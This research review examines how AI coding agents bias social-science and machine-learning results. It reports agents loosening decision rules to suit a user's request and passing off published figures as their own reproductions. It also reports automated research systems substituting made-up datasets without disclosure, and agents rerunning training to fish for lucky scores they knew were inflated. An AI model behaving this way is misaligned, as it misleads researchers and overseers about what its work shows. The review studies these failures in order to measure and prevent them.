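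Favorable results can be selected without anyone being dishonest. A user may suspect a bug and rerun the agent after a disappointing answer, but accept a pleasing one immediately. Or ten researchers may each run an agent once, and only the one who gets a positive result writes it up. Bertran and colleagues consider this the central challenge of cheap automated analyses. Ten runs would cost about $32 at the median cost in Gao and Xiao's experiment, whereas the human finance study took roughly 27 person-years.

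### Would agreement between agents be reassuring?

If every run gives the same answer, a user cannot pick the one they prefer. But the runs may agree because the agent makes the same analytical choice each time, and that choice may be a bad one.

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, tested this on the original finance data. They gave GPT-5.2 the instructions that the 164 human teams had received and ran it 158 times. Because the data were confidential, the model saw only a description of them, and the researchers ran its code. On the two hypotheses they examined in detail, all 158 runs fitted a trend line, compared with about 35% of the human teams. Most of the other teams averaged the relative changes from one period to the next, and about a third of all teams trimmed or capped extreme values, but no run did either.

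All 150 of Gao and Xiao's Claude agents also fitted trend lines, so this choice is not confined to one company's models. Gao and Xiao suspect that the wording of their instructions encouraged it. Wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the human teams in the finance study worked from the same instructions as GPT-5.2 and mostly chose other methods.

A narrower choice of methods did not always produce closer estimates. The interquartile range was smaller for GPT-5.2 than for the human teams on three of the six hypotheses, about equal on one and larger on two. One of those two concerned the share of client trades placed as market orders, where the range was 4.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.8 for the teams. These larger ranges count against a suggestion in Gao and Xiao's March version that disagreement among agents sets a lower bound on disagreement among humans. The agents' estimates were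 more clearly concentrated when the range included more extreme values. Their middle 80% was narrower than the teams' on five of the six hypotheses.

Habits shared across runs can also shift the estimate. Huang and colleagues matched every analysis to the nearest of a set of standard analysis paths and recalculated the estimates. The median change in market efficiency was then +3.5% a year for GPT-5.2 and −4.8% for the human teams. They call such differences "AI errors" but do not take a position on whether the AI or human estimates are right. The human teams may have been further from the truth here, because averaging daily relative changes and compounding them over a year creates a large downward bias. GPT-5.2 avoided this bias through its uniform preference for trend lines.

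More runs cannot reveal whether a shared habit is good or bad. Suppose the habit adds an error with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each run adds its own independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The total error has a standard deviation of

√(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16 for one run, and

√(3² + 1²/150) ≈ 3.00 for the average of 150 runs.

The other 149 runs remove almost none of the error, although they make the average look very precise.

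Repeated runs of one model lack the differences in training and belief that human teams bring to a question, unless a user supplies them. Miao and colleagues did so with personas, which reproduced 72% of an ideological gap among 42 human teams. Using several models helps to expose one model's habits. For the November version, Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 OpenAI Codex agents, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. The nonstandard error on volume fell from 10.7 to 1.7 points. Someone who used only Codex would have seen near-unanimous evidence that trading had shrunk, even though Opus agents usually found that it had grown.

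Agreement is more convincing on the quoted bid-ask spread, where the Claude and Codex agents both found a median decline of 6.2% a year. In the raw data, the spread fell from about 0.49 hundredths of a percent of the price in 2015 to 0.28 in 2024, which is also a decline of roughly 6% a year.

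## Can a user's belief or request push an agent towards a positive result?

The agents in Gao and Xiao's experiment all had the same neutral instructions, but real users often mention the answer they expect or ask for evidence to support a half-written paper. In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, Pepinsky (2026) says he has a hunch that an agent's reading of the results may depend on how the user phrases the prompt. He also warns that a user who hands over the work may not know what the agent left out.

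A user's phrasing affects how sycophantic a chat model is. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested three chat models and found sycophancy when users stated a belief but almost none when they asked a question. An agent analysing data might be harder to sway because the data constrain its answers. Experiments have consistently found that some requests can sway an agent, but their results conflict on whether a stated belief alone is enough.

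### Five personas, from sceptic to advocate

Bertran and colleagues spread their 4,946 runs over three datasets, four models and five personas. A persona is a short description, in the agent's instructions, of an analyst's beliefs or aims. One persona was neutral. A sceptical one suspected that the hypothesis was false. A confident one was convinced that it was true and wanted the result for a journal article, but still had to keep to sound practice. The other two told the agent to try many specifications and present the most favourable defensible one as its main result, and the stronger of these made this the agent's overriding goal.

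The hypotheses concerned red cards for darker-skinned footballers, the time programmers take with and without AI help, and the link between television news and political views. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity that agents had to estimate for each hypothesis, so agents with different personas could not reach different results simply by measuring different things.

On all three datasets, agents supported the hypothesis far more often under the strongest search persona than under the sceptical one. The gap was 34 percentage points on television news, the smallest of the three, and 66 points on programming, the largest. Most of it came from the search instructions. The sceptical and confident personas held opposite beliefs but did not ask for a search, and their results differed only modestly. Small samples are an unlikely explanation. If each persona had an equal share of the runs,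 it had about 330 per dataset, and the standard error of a difference between two personas was at most about

√(0.25/330 + 0.25/330) ≈ 0.039, or 4 percentage points.

None of the three datasets has an agreed answer, so these gaps are not error rates. The search instructions also changed several things at once. For example, they recommended one-sided tests, which halve the p-value whenever the estimate points in the predicted direction. A p-value of 0.08 becomes 0.04, which makes the result significant without any change to the data or the model.

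The AI auditor reacted to the search instructions too. The table gives the percentage of runs that it rejected.

| Model | Sceptical | Neutral | Confident | Search | Strongest search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
| All | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

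Overall, the auditor rejected almost the same share of runs whether the persona believed or doubted the hypothesis. The search instructions more than doubled that share. According to the auditor's comments, agents given these instructions searched through specifications and overstated their findings far more often. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not eliminate it. The auditor read each run's full transcript, including abandoned analyses, so a reader with only the final report would probably have caught fewer problems. The auditor also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models under test, and may have been lenient towards habits it shared.

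### When agents refuse

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, tested how Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex respond to requests in 640 sessions, using data from four papers that had reported null results. When the researchers openly asked for significant results, both agents refused and called the request misconduct.

According to Miao and colleagues, this experiment and the one by Bertran and colleagues found only modest shifts under neutral or directional framing. However, the agents searched for more favourable estimates when a prompt presented the search as a legitimate part of the analysis.

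The refusals therefore seem to depend on whether the agent recognises the request as improper. This protects against a user who explicitly asks the agent to cheat, but less so against one who asks for alternative specifications, which is normal and often good practice, and then wants the most favourable one reported as the main result.

### Belief without a request

Miao and colleagues gave agents a belief but did not ask for any particular result. On immigration, one persona wanted tougher laws and thought immigration undermines support for the welfare state. The opposing persona wanted looser laws and thought immigration might even increase that support. Both persona prompts ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously.

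The experiment also covered coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Twenty agents per persona worked on each question, using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The comparisons below include only the 137 of 160 reports that passed the AI review.

The immigration data come from an international survey of about 152,000 people. Agents had to estimate the change in support for government welfare when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Pro-immigration agents tended to report an increase and anti-immigration agents a decrease, with an average gap of 2.0 percentage points. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was 2.8 points.

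The conflict between the two groups of agents also looked far sharper than the one between the two groups of human teams when judged by statistical significance. The gap in Z statistics (each estimate divided by its standard error) was 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, leaving the rest of the data intact. This removed any systematic link between immigration and support for welfare, but the two personas still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.8 points. At least one group's average was therefore 0.4 points or more from zero. Both groups analysed the same shuffled file, so a chance pattern left by the shuffle can't explain the gap on its own. The groups would also have had to interpret that pattern differently.

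The gap on shuffled data was two-fifths of the gap on real data, so the real data gave agents more ways to reach different results. Some of its immigration measures record the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad), while others record the flow (net arrivals). Other choices being equal, the odds of a positive estimate were about nine times lower with a stock measure and about five times higher with a flow measure.

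The results on the other three questions also followed the personas. Agents with pro-coffee personas reported greater benefits from coffee than those with personas that distrusted it. Agents with personas that believed in the effects of social media or gut bacteria reported larger effects than those with sceptical personas. Miao and colleagues found a similar gap on immigration when they used Codex with GPT-5.4, and also when they told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate.

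### How a belief gets into the result

Each agent worked in ten rounds, fitting ten models per round and reviewing its earlier results before designing the next ten. In the first round, agents with opposing personas produced nearly identical estimates on all four questions, but the gap then widened steadily. Their beliefs seem to have affected how they reacted to results more than how they first planned to analyse the data.

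Two agents' notes on the immigration data show how this can happen. Both agents fitted simple regressions that pooled all countries and found small, mostly negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took these as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the comparison and decided to adjust for them.

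The pro-immigration agent's suspicion was reasonable, and a careful analyst with no view on immigration might have made the same adjustment. Across all the agents' models, this adjustment made a positive estimate slightly less likely. The bias arose because the agents looked less hard for problems in welcome estimates than in unwelcome ones.

Over many rounds, such reactions steered the agents towards different methods. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using a flow measure and used stock measures less often. Generally, the more positive the estimates a choice tended to give, the more the pro-immigration agents favoured it compared with the anti-immigration agents (rank correlation 0.72). Miao and colleagues call this exploration.

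The second route is selection. After the tenth round, each agent had to pick one of its 100 models as its main finding. On every question, the chosen model agreed with the persona more than the average tenth-round model did. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the final gap.

The agents did not simply choose the most extreme result. Among 4,392 reviewed models of the immigration data, the middle 95% of estimates covered a range of 4.0 percentage points. If they roughly followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was

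4.0 / 3.92 ≈ 1.0 point,

so the 2.0-point gap between personas was about two standard deviations. The highest and lowest of 100 independent draws from such a curve would be about five standard deviations apart on average. An agent's 100 models are far from independent, so the real limit was lower. Even so, someone who deliberately picked the extremes could probably have produced a wider gap.

In the school data, controlling for spending makes the class-size effect too small to distinguish from zero. An agent that expects small classes to help might keep trying models that omit spending (exploration). It might try models with and without spending but report only the larger estimate (selection). Or it might report both estimates and decide afterwards that one significant result out of two is enough to answer yes.

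### The same estimates, a different verdict

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) measured this third possibility by separating the choice of methods from the final verdict. The methods determine the estimates, and a decision rule then determines the verdict. The rule might require, for example, that at least four of six estimates be negative and significant.

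They used the same immigration survey to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each completed 20 runs under three sets of instructions. The first was neutral, the second opened by telling the agent that it believed the hypothesis and supported tougher immigration laws, and the third asked it to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. The table shows how many of the 20 runs declared support for the hypothesis.

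| Agent | Neutral | Stated belief | Request for supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The stated belief barely changed the average estimate for both agents, which was −0.008 standard deviations with neutral instructions and −0.007 with the belief. The request raised the share of Claude Code's verdicts in favour from 10% to 90%, but barely changed Codex's verdicts. Among human teams, 8 of 72 (11%) had declared support.

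Claude Code's estimates changed far less than its verdicts. The share of estimates that were negative and significant rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias affected interpretation but had little effect on estimation.

However, stable estimates do not rule out selection. In a typical neutral run, Claude Code produced 53 estimates, of which about

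53 × 0.187 ≈ 10

were negative and significant. An agent that wanted to support the hypothesis could build its conclusion on those ten, and a chart of all 53 would look the same as before. Selection of this kind is what the request asked for, and it is also the step that widened the gap between personas in the experiment by Miao and colleagues.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to Claude Code leaving out its decision rule, and only occasionally to it weakening one. Its written plans contained an explicit rule in 11 of 20 cases with neutral instructions, and in 8 of 20 with the request.

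Their own counts suggest that missing rules in the plans explain very little of the change. Under neutral instructions, both runs that declared support came from the nine without a rule. If runs without a rule had continued to declare support at that rate, the request would have produced about

12 × 2/9 ≈ 2.7

supportive verdicts instead of 18. Runs with a rule changed too. At most 12 of the 18 supportive verdicts can have come from runs without one, so at least 6 of the 8 runs that did write a rule also declared support. None of the 11 had done so under neutral instructions.

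The larger change was in the agent's conclusions. The agent quoted a rule from the plan in 10 of the 20 conclusions in the neutral condition, compared with 2 of the 20 after the request. A rule in the plan evidently helps little if the agent can ignore it later.

In three runs, Claude Code openly loosened its standard. In one, it acknowledged that the answer depended on which summary it used, then chose a count of estimates instead of the non-significant overall test that its own main specification called for. In another, it wrote a new rule that counted 16 of 18 estimates in the predicted direction as support. The rule ignores whether the estimates are significant and treats 18 overlapping analyses of one survey almost as if they were separate evidence.

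Codex stated a rule in none of its neutral plans and in three after the request. Five runs after the request, compared with one before, used a rule that accepted a significant negative estimate for either the stock or the flow of immigrants, which gives the hypothesis two chances to pass. No run raised its significance threshold to 0.10.

### Results that no one could reproduce

A user can also tell the agent what number it ought to find. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* using SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark with the data and code behind 54 published papers and 221 questions about the results. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex had to run the code and answer each question, three times over.

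Ten of the questions were impossible to answer because the necessary data were missing. For example, one paper on cheating in online surveys used a German and an American sample, but its public archive held only the German one. A question about the American sample was therefore unanswerable, and it included an instruction to write "No Data" if the data were missing.

The researchers tried three versions. In the first, the agent had only the archive. In the second, it could also read the published paper. In the third, it had the paper and was asked to select results that matched the published ones. The table shows how often each agent correctly recognised an impossible question.

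| Agent | Archive only | With the paper | With the paper and the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Codex | 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

When the agents failed, they tended to present a figure from the paper as their own output. A reader would then believe that an independent check had confirmed the result, when none had taken place.

The paper describes both agents as becoming less accurate under the request, but for Claude Code it compares the score under the request with the score from the archive-only version. That mixes the effect of the request with the effect of seeing the published answer. When both versions include the published paper, only Codex got worse, falling from 27 correct answers out of 30 to 18. Claude Code rose from 19 to 21, which is too small a change to mean much. Codex's drop is larger, but it is still based on only ten different questions.

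Having access to the paper was enough to bias Claude Code's results, even without a request to match the paper's findings. This resembles the problem of remembered findings, except that the agent could read the expected answer in a file.

The request also raised Codex's accuracy across all 221 questions, from 65.4% with the paper alone to 74.1%, and reduced the share of questions it gave up on from 12.2% to 0.5%. Pressure to reach a known answer apparently made the agent more persistent in fixing broken code, but also less likely to report that data were missing. A user who saw only the higher accuracy would miss this second effect.

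### Is a belief enough?

Miao and colleagues found that a belief was enough to make the agents' conclusions differ, but Bertran and colleagues found only a modest effect, and Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues detected none. The effect in Liu's experiment with investment returns was somewhere in between. Opus's share of positive conclusions rose by 15 percentage points after a hint that a signal existed.

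Miao et al. and Alizadeh, Gilardi et al. used the same immigration survey, so the choice of question can't explain the sharpest disagreement. The gap between personas persisted when Miao et al. fixed the quantity to be estimated in advance, so freedom to choose that quantity doesn't explain the disagreement either.

The number of analyses is a more plausible explanation, because an agent with more results has more to choose from, but having many results is not sufficient. Every agent in the experiment by Miao and colleagues fitted 100 models. Claude Code averaged 53 in the other experiment, and one of its neutral runs produced 107, but the stated belief did not change its average estimate. An agent may also need a chance to react to its results, since the personas barely differed in the first round.

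Codex resisted the request for supporting evidence even though suitable results were available. Its neutral runs averaged 18 estimates each, about four of them negative and significant, and an agent intent on meeting the request could have built a case on those.

An agent's response to such requests clearly depends on the model. Under similar requests, nearly all of Claude Code's verdicts on immigration changed and hardly any of Codex's did, but on the impossible reproduction questions only Codex got worse. Neither product is reliably safer, and the two experiments used different versions of both.

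For beliefs, differences between models are a less convincing explanation. Stated beliefs had a weak effect on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and a strong effect on the older Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so newer models might resist better. But the models Bertran and colleagues tested were older still, and stated beliefs moved them only modestly. None of these teams ran both experimental designs on the same model.

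The studies probably disagree in part because they measured different things. Miao and colleagues compared the single estimate that each agent chose to report. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, so an agent could fit an unbiased set of models, report the one that best suited the user, and show no bias on their measure. Averaging also dilutes any gradual drift, because early estimates count as much as late ones.

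The verdicts should reflect selection, and they moved slightly towards the stated belief, from 5 of 40 runs to 9 of 40 for the two agents together. With so few runs, this could easily be chance, but the experiment also had little power to detect a moderate effect. Starting from 2 supportive runs out of 20, Claude Code would have needed at least 9 out of 20 with the stated belief for Fisher's exact test to find a significant difference. The test would usually have missed a rise of 15 percentage points, like the one Liu found for Opus.

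Among human researchers, whether beliefs appear to matter also depends on whether one examines estimates or verdicts. In the immigration study, teams with anti-immigration views had an average estimate of −0.013 standard deviations, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams, but 2 of 24 teams in each group concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

The procedure may be the most important difference. Miao and colleagues call their personas belief-only, and the personas never requested a particular result. But the personas also told agents to trust their own judgment about which findings were most credible, and the instructions told agents to recall their perspective at the start of every round. The agents then had to vary their methods, revise them after seeing the results, and choose one model out of 100. A belief could therefore influence the search in each of the ten rounds, and then determine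 which model the agent reported.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues stated the belief once, at the start of the prompt. Their agents wrote a research plan and then gave a verdict on the hypothesis as a whole. Claude Code often fitted more models than it had planned, but it did not have to present one of them as the answer. Bertran and colleagues also stated the belief only in the instructions, and they told the confident persona to remain transparent about the strength of the evidence.

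An experiment could separate these explanations by repeating the immigration analysis with one model and changing one part of the procedure at a time. One version would drop the reminders about the agent's perspective. Another would keep them but have the agent report the median of its 100 estimates instead of choosing one. If the gap between personas shrank mainly in the first version, the repeated prompting would be responsible. If it shrank mainly in the second, most of the bias would come from the final choice, and any user who asks an agent for its single best result could cause it.

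## How does repeated search turn noise into apparent progress?

An agent can reach an inflated result without being told what to find, just by trying many methods and keeping the one with the best score. Agents that build prediction models are designed to work this way. They propose a model, train it, score it on data held back from training, and keep it if it beats the best score so far. They then propose another, often a variation on the current best, repeating this for hours or days.

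Each score depends partly on luck, because some models happen to suit the particular cases in the held-back data. Choosing the model with the highest score favours lucky models as well as good ones, so the chosen model's score is too high on average, even when each score on its own is an unbiased estimate.

### The best of twenty equal methods

Suppose an agent compares 20 methods on 1,000 test cases, and each method would be right 80% of the time on an endless supply of new cases. The standard error of one method's score is

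√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or 1.3 percentage points.

If the methods err independently, their scores scatter around 80% in roughly a bell curve. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winner appears better than it is by

1.87 × 1.26 ≈ 2.4 points.

The agent would report an accuracy of about 82.4%, but the winner would be right on 80% of new cases, the same as the other 19.

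This bias grows slowly with the number of methods, from 1.5 points for the best of 5 to 3.2 for the best of 100 and 4.1 for the best of 1,000. It also shrinks slowly as the test set grows, so the agent would need about 22,000 test cases to keep it below half a point for the best of 20.

Methods scored on the same cases usually share many of their mistakes, which reduces the bias. Shared luck moves every score up or down together, so it doesn't affect which method scores highest. If the errors of any two methods have a correlation of 0.75, the best of 20 looks only 1.2 points better than it is.

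Real differences between the methods also help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how far the best candidate's measured gain overstates its true gain on a fresh set of cases:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ is the earlier 1.87 (for 20 candidates), and h² is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences. In the first example h² is 0. If the real differences were as large as the noise, h² would be 0.5 and the winner would score about 3.3 points above the average method. Half of that lead would be luck, so an agent can find a better method and still exaggerate how much better it is.

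The loop can also accept harmful changes. The same paper considers a change that makes a model worse by exactly one standard error. It will look like an improvement 16% of the time by luck, and in those cases its measured effect is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. With a standard error of 1.3 points, a real loss of 1.3 points then looks, on average, like a gain of about 0.7. An agent that independently tests ten such changes has an 82% chance of seeing at least one apparent improvement.

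Once a method wins by luck, real progress is harder to recognise. If the current best method has a true accuracy of 80% but a recorded score of 82.4%, a new method with a true accuracy of 81.5% has only about a one in four chance of beating that score.

### When each attempt depends on the last score

The bias described so far would arise even if the agent had chosen all 20 methods before seeing any results. In practice, the agent reads each score before deciding what to try next, which statisticians call adaptive data analysis. This can make the bias much larger.

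Suppose an agent is tested on 1,000 yes-or-no cases whose answers come from coin flips, so no method can be expected to beat 50% on new cases. The agent submits 100 sets of random guesses and sees only each set's score. The best set will score about 54%, but the agent can do better by using all 100 scores. It flips every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote across all 100 sets on each case. After the flips, the sets match the test answers about 51.3% of the time on average, and the vote combines these small advantages. The majority vote scores about 60% on the test cases but still 50% on new ones.

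Every score came from the same 1,000 cases, so each decision carried a little information about those cases into the final model, even though the agent never saw the answers. A reviewer who examined these steps one at a time might not object to any of them, because reading a score, dropping ideas that do badly and combining the ones that do well are all normal practice.

In 2015 Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy called the reusable holdout. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can consult the held-back data, or holdout, only through a program. For each question, such as how accurate a model is, the program computes the answer on both datasets. If the two answers agree to within a tolerance, the program returns the training answer, and the analyst learns only that the holdout answer is close to it. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout answer with random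 noise added and counts it against a fixed limit on such answers. The program also varies the tolerance slightly at random so that the analyst cannot work out the exact holdout answers from the pattern of replies.

In the coin-flip example, most random guesses would score about the same on both datasets, so the agent would mostly receive training scores. Its vote would score well on the training data but about 50% on the holdout. The program would detect the difference and report a figure near 50%.

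The mathematics behind such methods depends on how many different models could have come out of the search. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state a version of a theorem by Dwork and colleagues. If the search can end in at most M models, and the holdout has n cases, then with probability 1 − δ the holdout score of every one of those models is within

√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

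of its true accuracy. The agent in the coin-flip example learned whether each of 100 sets was above or below 50%, which allows 2^100 possible outcomes. With δ = 0.05 the formula permits an error of up to 19 points, and the vote produced one of 10.

Bertran, Roth and Wu tested a stricter rule, adapted from a method for competition leaderboards. After each submission, the agent learns only whether it has beaten its best score so far. The answer is usually no, which reveals little. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the seventh improvement could have arisen in about 14 million ways. Because the formula uses the logarithm of that number, the margin of error with 5,000 holdout cases rises only from 2.4 points for the first model to 4.7 for the seventh.

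### Four suspected faults in automated research

The loop becomes harder to inspect when one system also designs the experiments and writes the paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two such open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four suspected faults: choosing easy datasets, training on test data, reporting whichever metric looked best, and selecting experiments by their test results.

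The researchers invented a task to prevent the systems from relying on remembered answers. Each case is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the string is acceptable. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in the fourth position.

For the first fault, each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, which were listed in random order under meaningless names with a reference score for each. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. Random picking would produce that set about once in 4,845 tries. It showed no preference for easy or hard datasets. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices evenly over five levels of difficulty when the list had no reference scores. When the scores were visible, the easiest level's share of its choices rose from 18% to 47%. Easy datasets had high reference scores,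 so this preference would raise the accuracy in the final paper but would not make the reference scores easier to beat.

To detect training on test data, Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that has learned the rule perfectly then scores 80% or 70%, so a higher score is suspicious. Neither system used the test labels in any of its 20 runs, and the suspicious scores came from changes to the dataset. In five runs, The AI Scientist v2 replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or one it had made up, and it reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in four of them. Agent Laboratory altered the data in two runs and did not mention the change in either paper. The AI Scientist v2 also sometimes left such changes out of its papers.

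To test for the third fault, the researchers let the systems choose between two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to cases with many shapes and the other to cases with many colours. They added errors to the test labels that lowered one measure more than the other. When the shape measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the lower score. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape measure, which gave the higher score in those runs, but three runs are too few to suggest that it chose the measure for that reason. The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both, though in 16 of its 40 runs it replaced them with measures of its own.

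The fourth suspicion proved correct. Both systems use a language model to judge their completed experiments and decide which to develop or report, and this judge can see the test results. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, whose training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order. They then reversed the order of the test scores in a second version, so the best experiment on training and validation data had the worst test score. A judge that ignored test scores would choose the same experiments from both versions. The table shows how often the judge chose each experiment, as a percentage of 200 trials per version.

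| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory: original | Agent Laboratory: reversed | AI Scientist v2: original | AI Scientist v2: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the best test score about half the time, even though that experiment ranked last on everything else. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted less. The 200 trials were ten repeats of 20 projects, so they provide less information than 200 separate projects would, but the shifts are large.

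The judge's use of the test score to choose a model is defensible, because a model that does well in training and badly on the test set may well have overfitted. The mistake is to present the same score in the paper as if it had played no part in the choice. The paper shows only the winning experiment, so an auditor has a better chance of noticing the selection in the logs.

The experiment measures how the judge chooses, not how much the reported scores are inflated. If five methods were all 80% accurate, the highest score among them would overstate accuracy by only about half a percentage point with the 10,000 test cases used here, and by about two points with 500. Both systems also ran on language models that are now old.

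### Running the same method again

An agent can also search by repeating one method until it gets lucky. The research group Epoch AI saw this in InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can invent a machine-learning method as good as a recent human one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to devise a new technique for post-training, the later stage of training a language model, that would beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper that introduced that technique.

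Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain over the baseline, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although both agents had reported larger gains. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the agents stopped making progress, they launched many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). The transcripts show that both agents recognised that this would inflate their scores.

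Choosing a separate winner for each dataset is an especially effective way to collect luck. Suppose an agent repeats a useless method ten times on four datasets, and each score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point. If it picks the single run with the best average, that average will be too high by about

1.54 × 1/√4 ≈ 0.8 points,

because good and bad luck partly cancel across the four datasets. If it picks the best score on each dataset, nothing cancels and the average is too high by 1.5 points. The scores it submits may also come from four different models, so no single model need perform as well as the report implies.

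On a generous reading, Sol's submission achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye reduced this to 15% by correcting for both lucky reruns and how much Sol's method slowed training. The remaining gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to.

The reruns differ from the coin-flip example because the agents knew what they were doing, although it is unclear how far they intended to cheat. The evidence covers only one task and one human method. Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra scored best, and it partly rebuilt that method without naming it.

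### The gap between validation and test scores

MLE-bench tests agents on past data-science contests from the website Kaggle. An agent receives a contest's data without the test labels, builds as many models as it can in the time allowed, and submits one. The benchmark compares the agent's test score with those of the human entrants, so a percentile of 70 means that the agent beat 70% of them.

The agent has to choose its submission by validation scores. Researchers often compare this choice with the oracle choice, the agent's model with the best hidden test score. The difference between the two models' test scores is the selection gap. It measures how much performance the agent loses by choosing the wrong model, whereas the bias in the first example is how much the winner's score overstates its performance.

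Even a perfect selection rule would leave a gap, because the oracle picks the luckiest model on the test set and so benefits from the same bias. With the 20 equal methods above, the oracle's choice would score 2.4 points higher than a typical method, even though there is no better method to find. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, likewise note that part of the gap is unavoidable noise.

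Brilliantov and colleagues measured how far an agent's chosen submission fell short of the oracle under several ways of organising a 24-hour search with the model GLM 5.2. The gap was 6.8 percentile points when the agent made many independent attempts and submitted the one it judged best, but only 1.9 points when it worked in one continuous session. They suggest that an agent in a single session keeps using the same validation procedure, so its scores are easier to compare.

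More search widened the gap in a further experiment on 14 contests. The table gives percentiles.

| Organisation of the search | Agent's choice | Oracle choice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.5 | 69.3 | 2.8 |
| One agent with helpers | 63.6 | 67.4 | 3.8 |
| Three separate agents | 67.8 | 71.8 | 4.0 |
| Three agents exchanging messages | 58.9 | 68.6 | 9.7 |

Tripling the number of agents raised the oracle choice by 2.5 points but improved the submitted model by only 1.3. The three agents that could exchange messages produced a best model nearly as good as the single agent's, but their submissions were much worse. They apparently had trouble recognising their best model. With 14 contests, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

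*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) examines how the effect changes over time. It cites a 2025 experiment in which choosing by test score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. In the paper's own experiment on 30 contests, agents powered by Gemini 3.0 Pro searched for 72 hours. In one version, each agent chose its own data split and reported its own validation scores. In the other, a separate program scored every model on the same hidden cases.

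| Mean percentile | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports its own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Separate program scores every model | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

Agents that scored themselves did not improve over the last two days of search, while the others kept improving. The paper's text gives slightly smaller differences, 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. In both sets of figures, most of the harm was already present at 24 hours. The later growth is less certain because each average has a standard error of 3 to 4 points.

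### Noise in the scores or overfitting to the data?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues wanted to know whether the agents that scored themselves had overfitted to their validation data or had compared unreliable scores. In their second version, the agents trained on 80% of the labelled data. Scores on a hidden 10% guided the search, and they kept another hidden 10% for choosing the final model. If the search had overfitted to the first hidden part, choosing the final model by those scores should have led to worse test results over time. But test results kept improving, and choosing by the second hidden part made little difference. The gap to the oracle was about 4 points after 24 hours and slightly less after 72.

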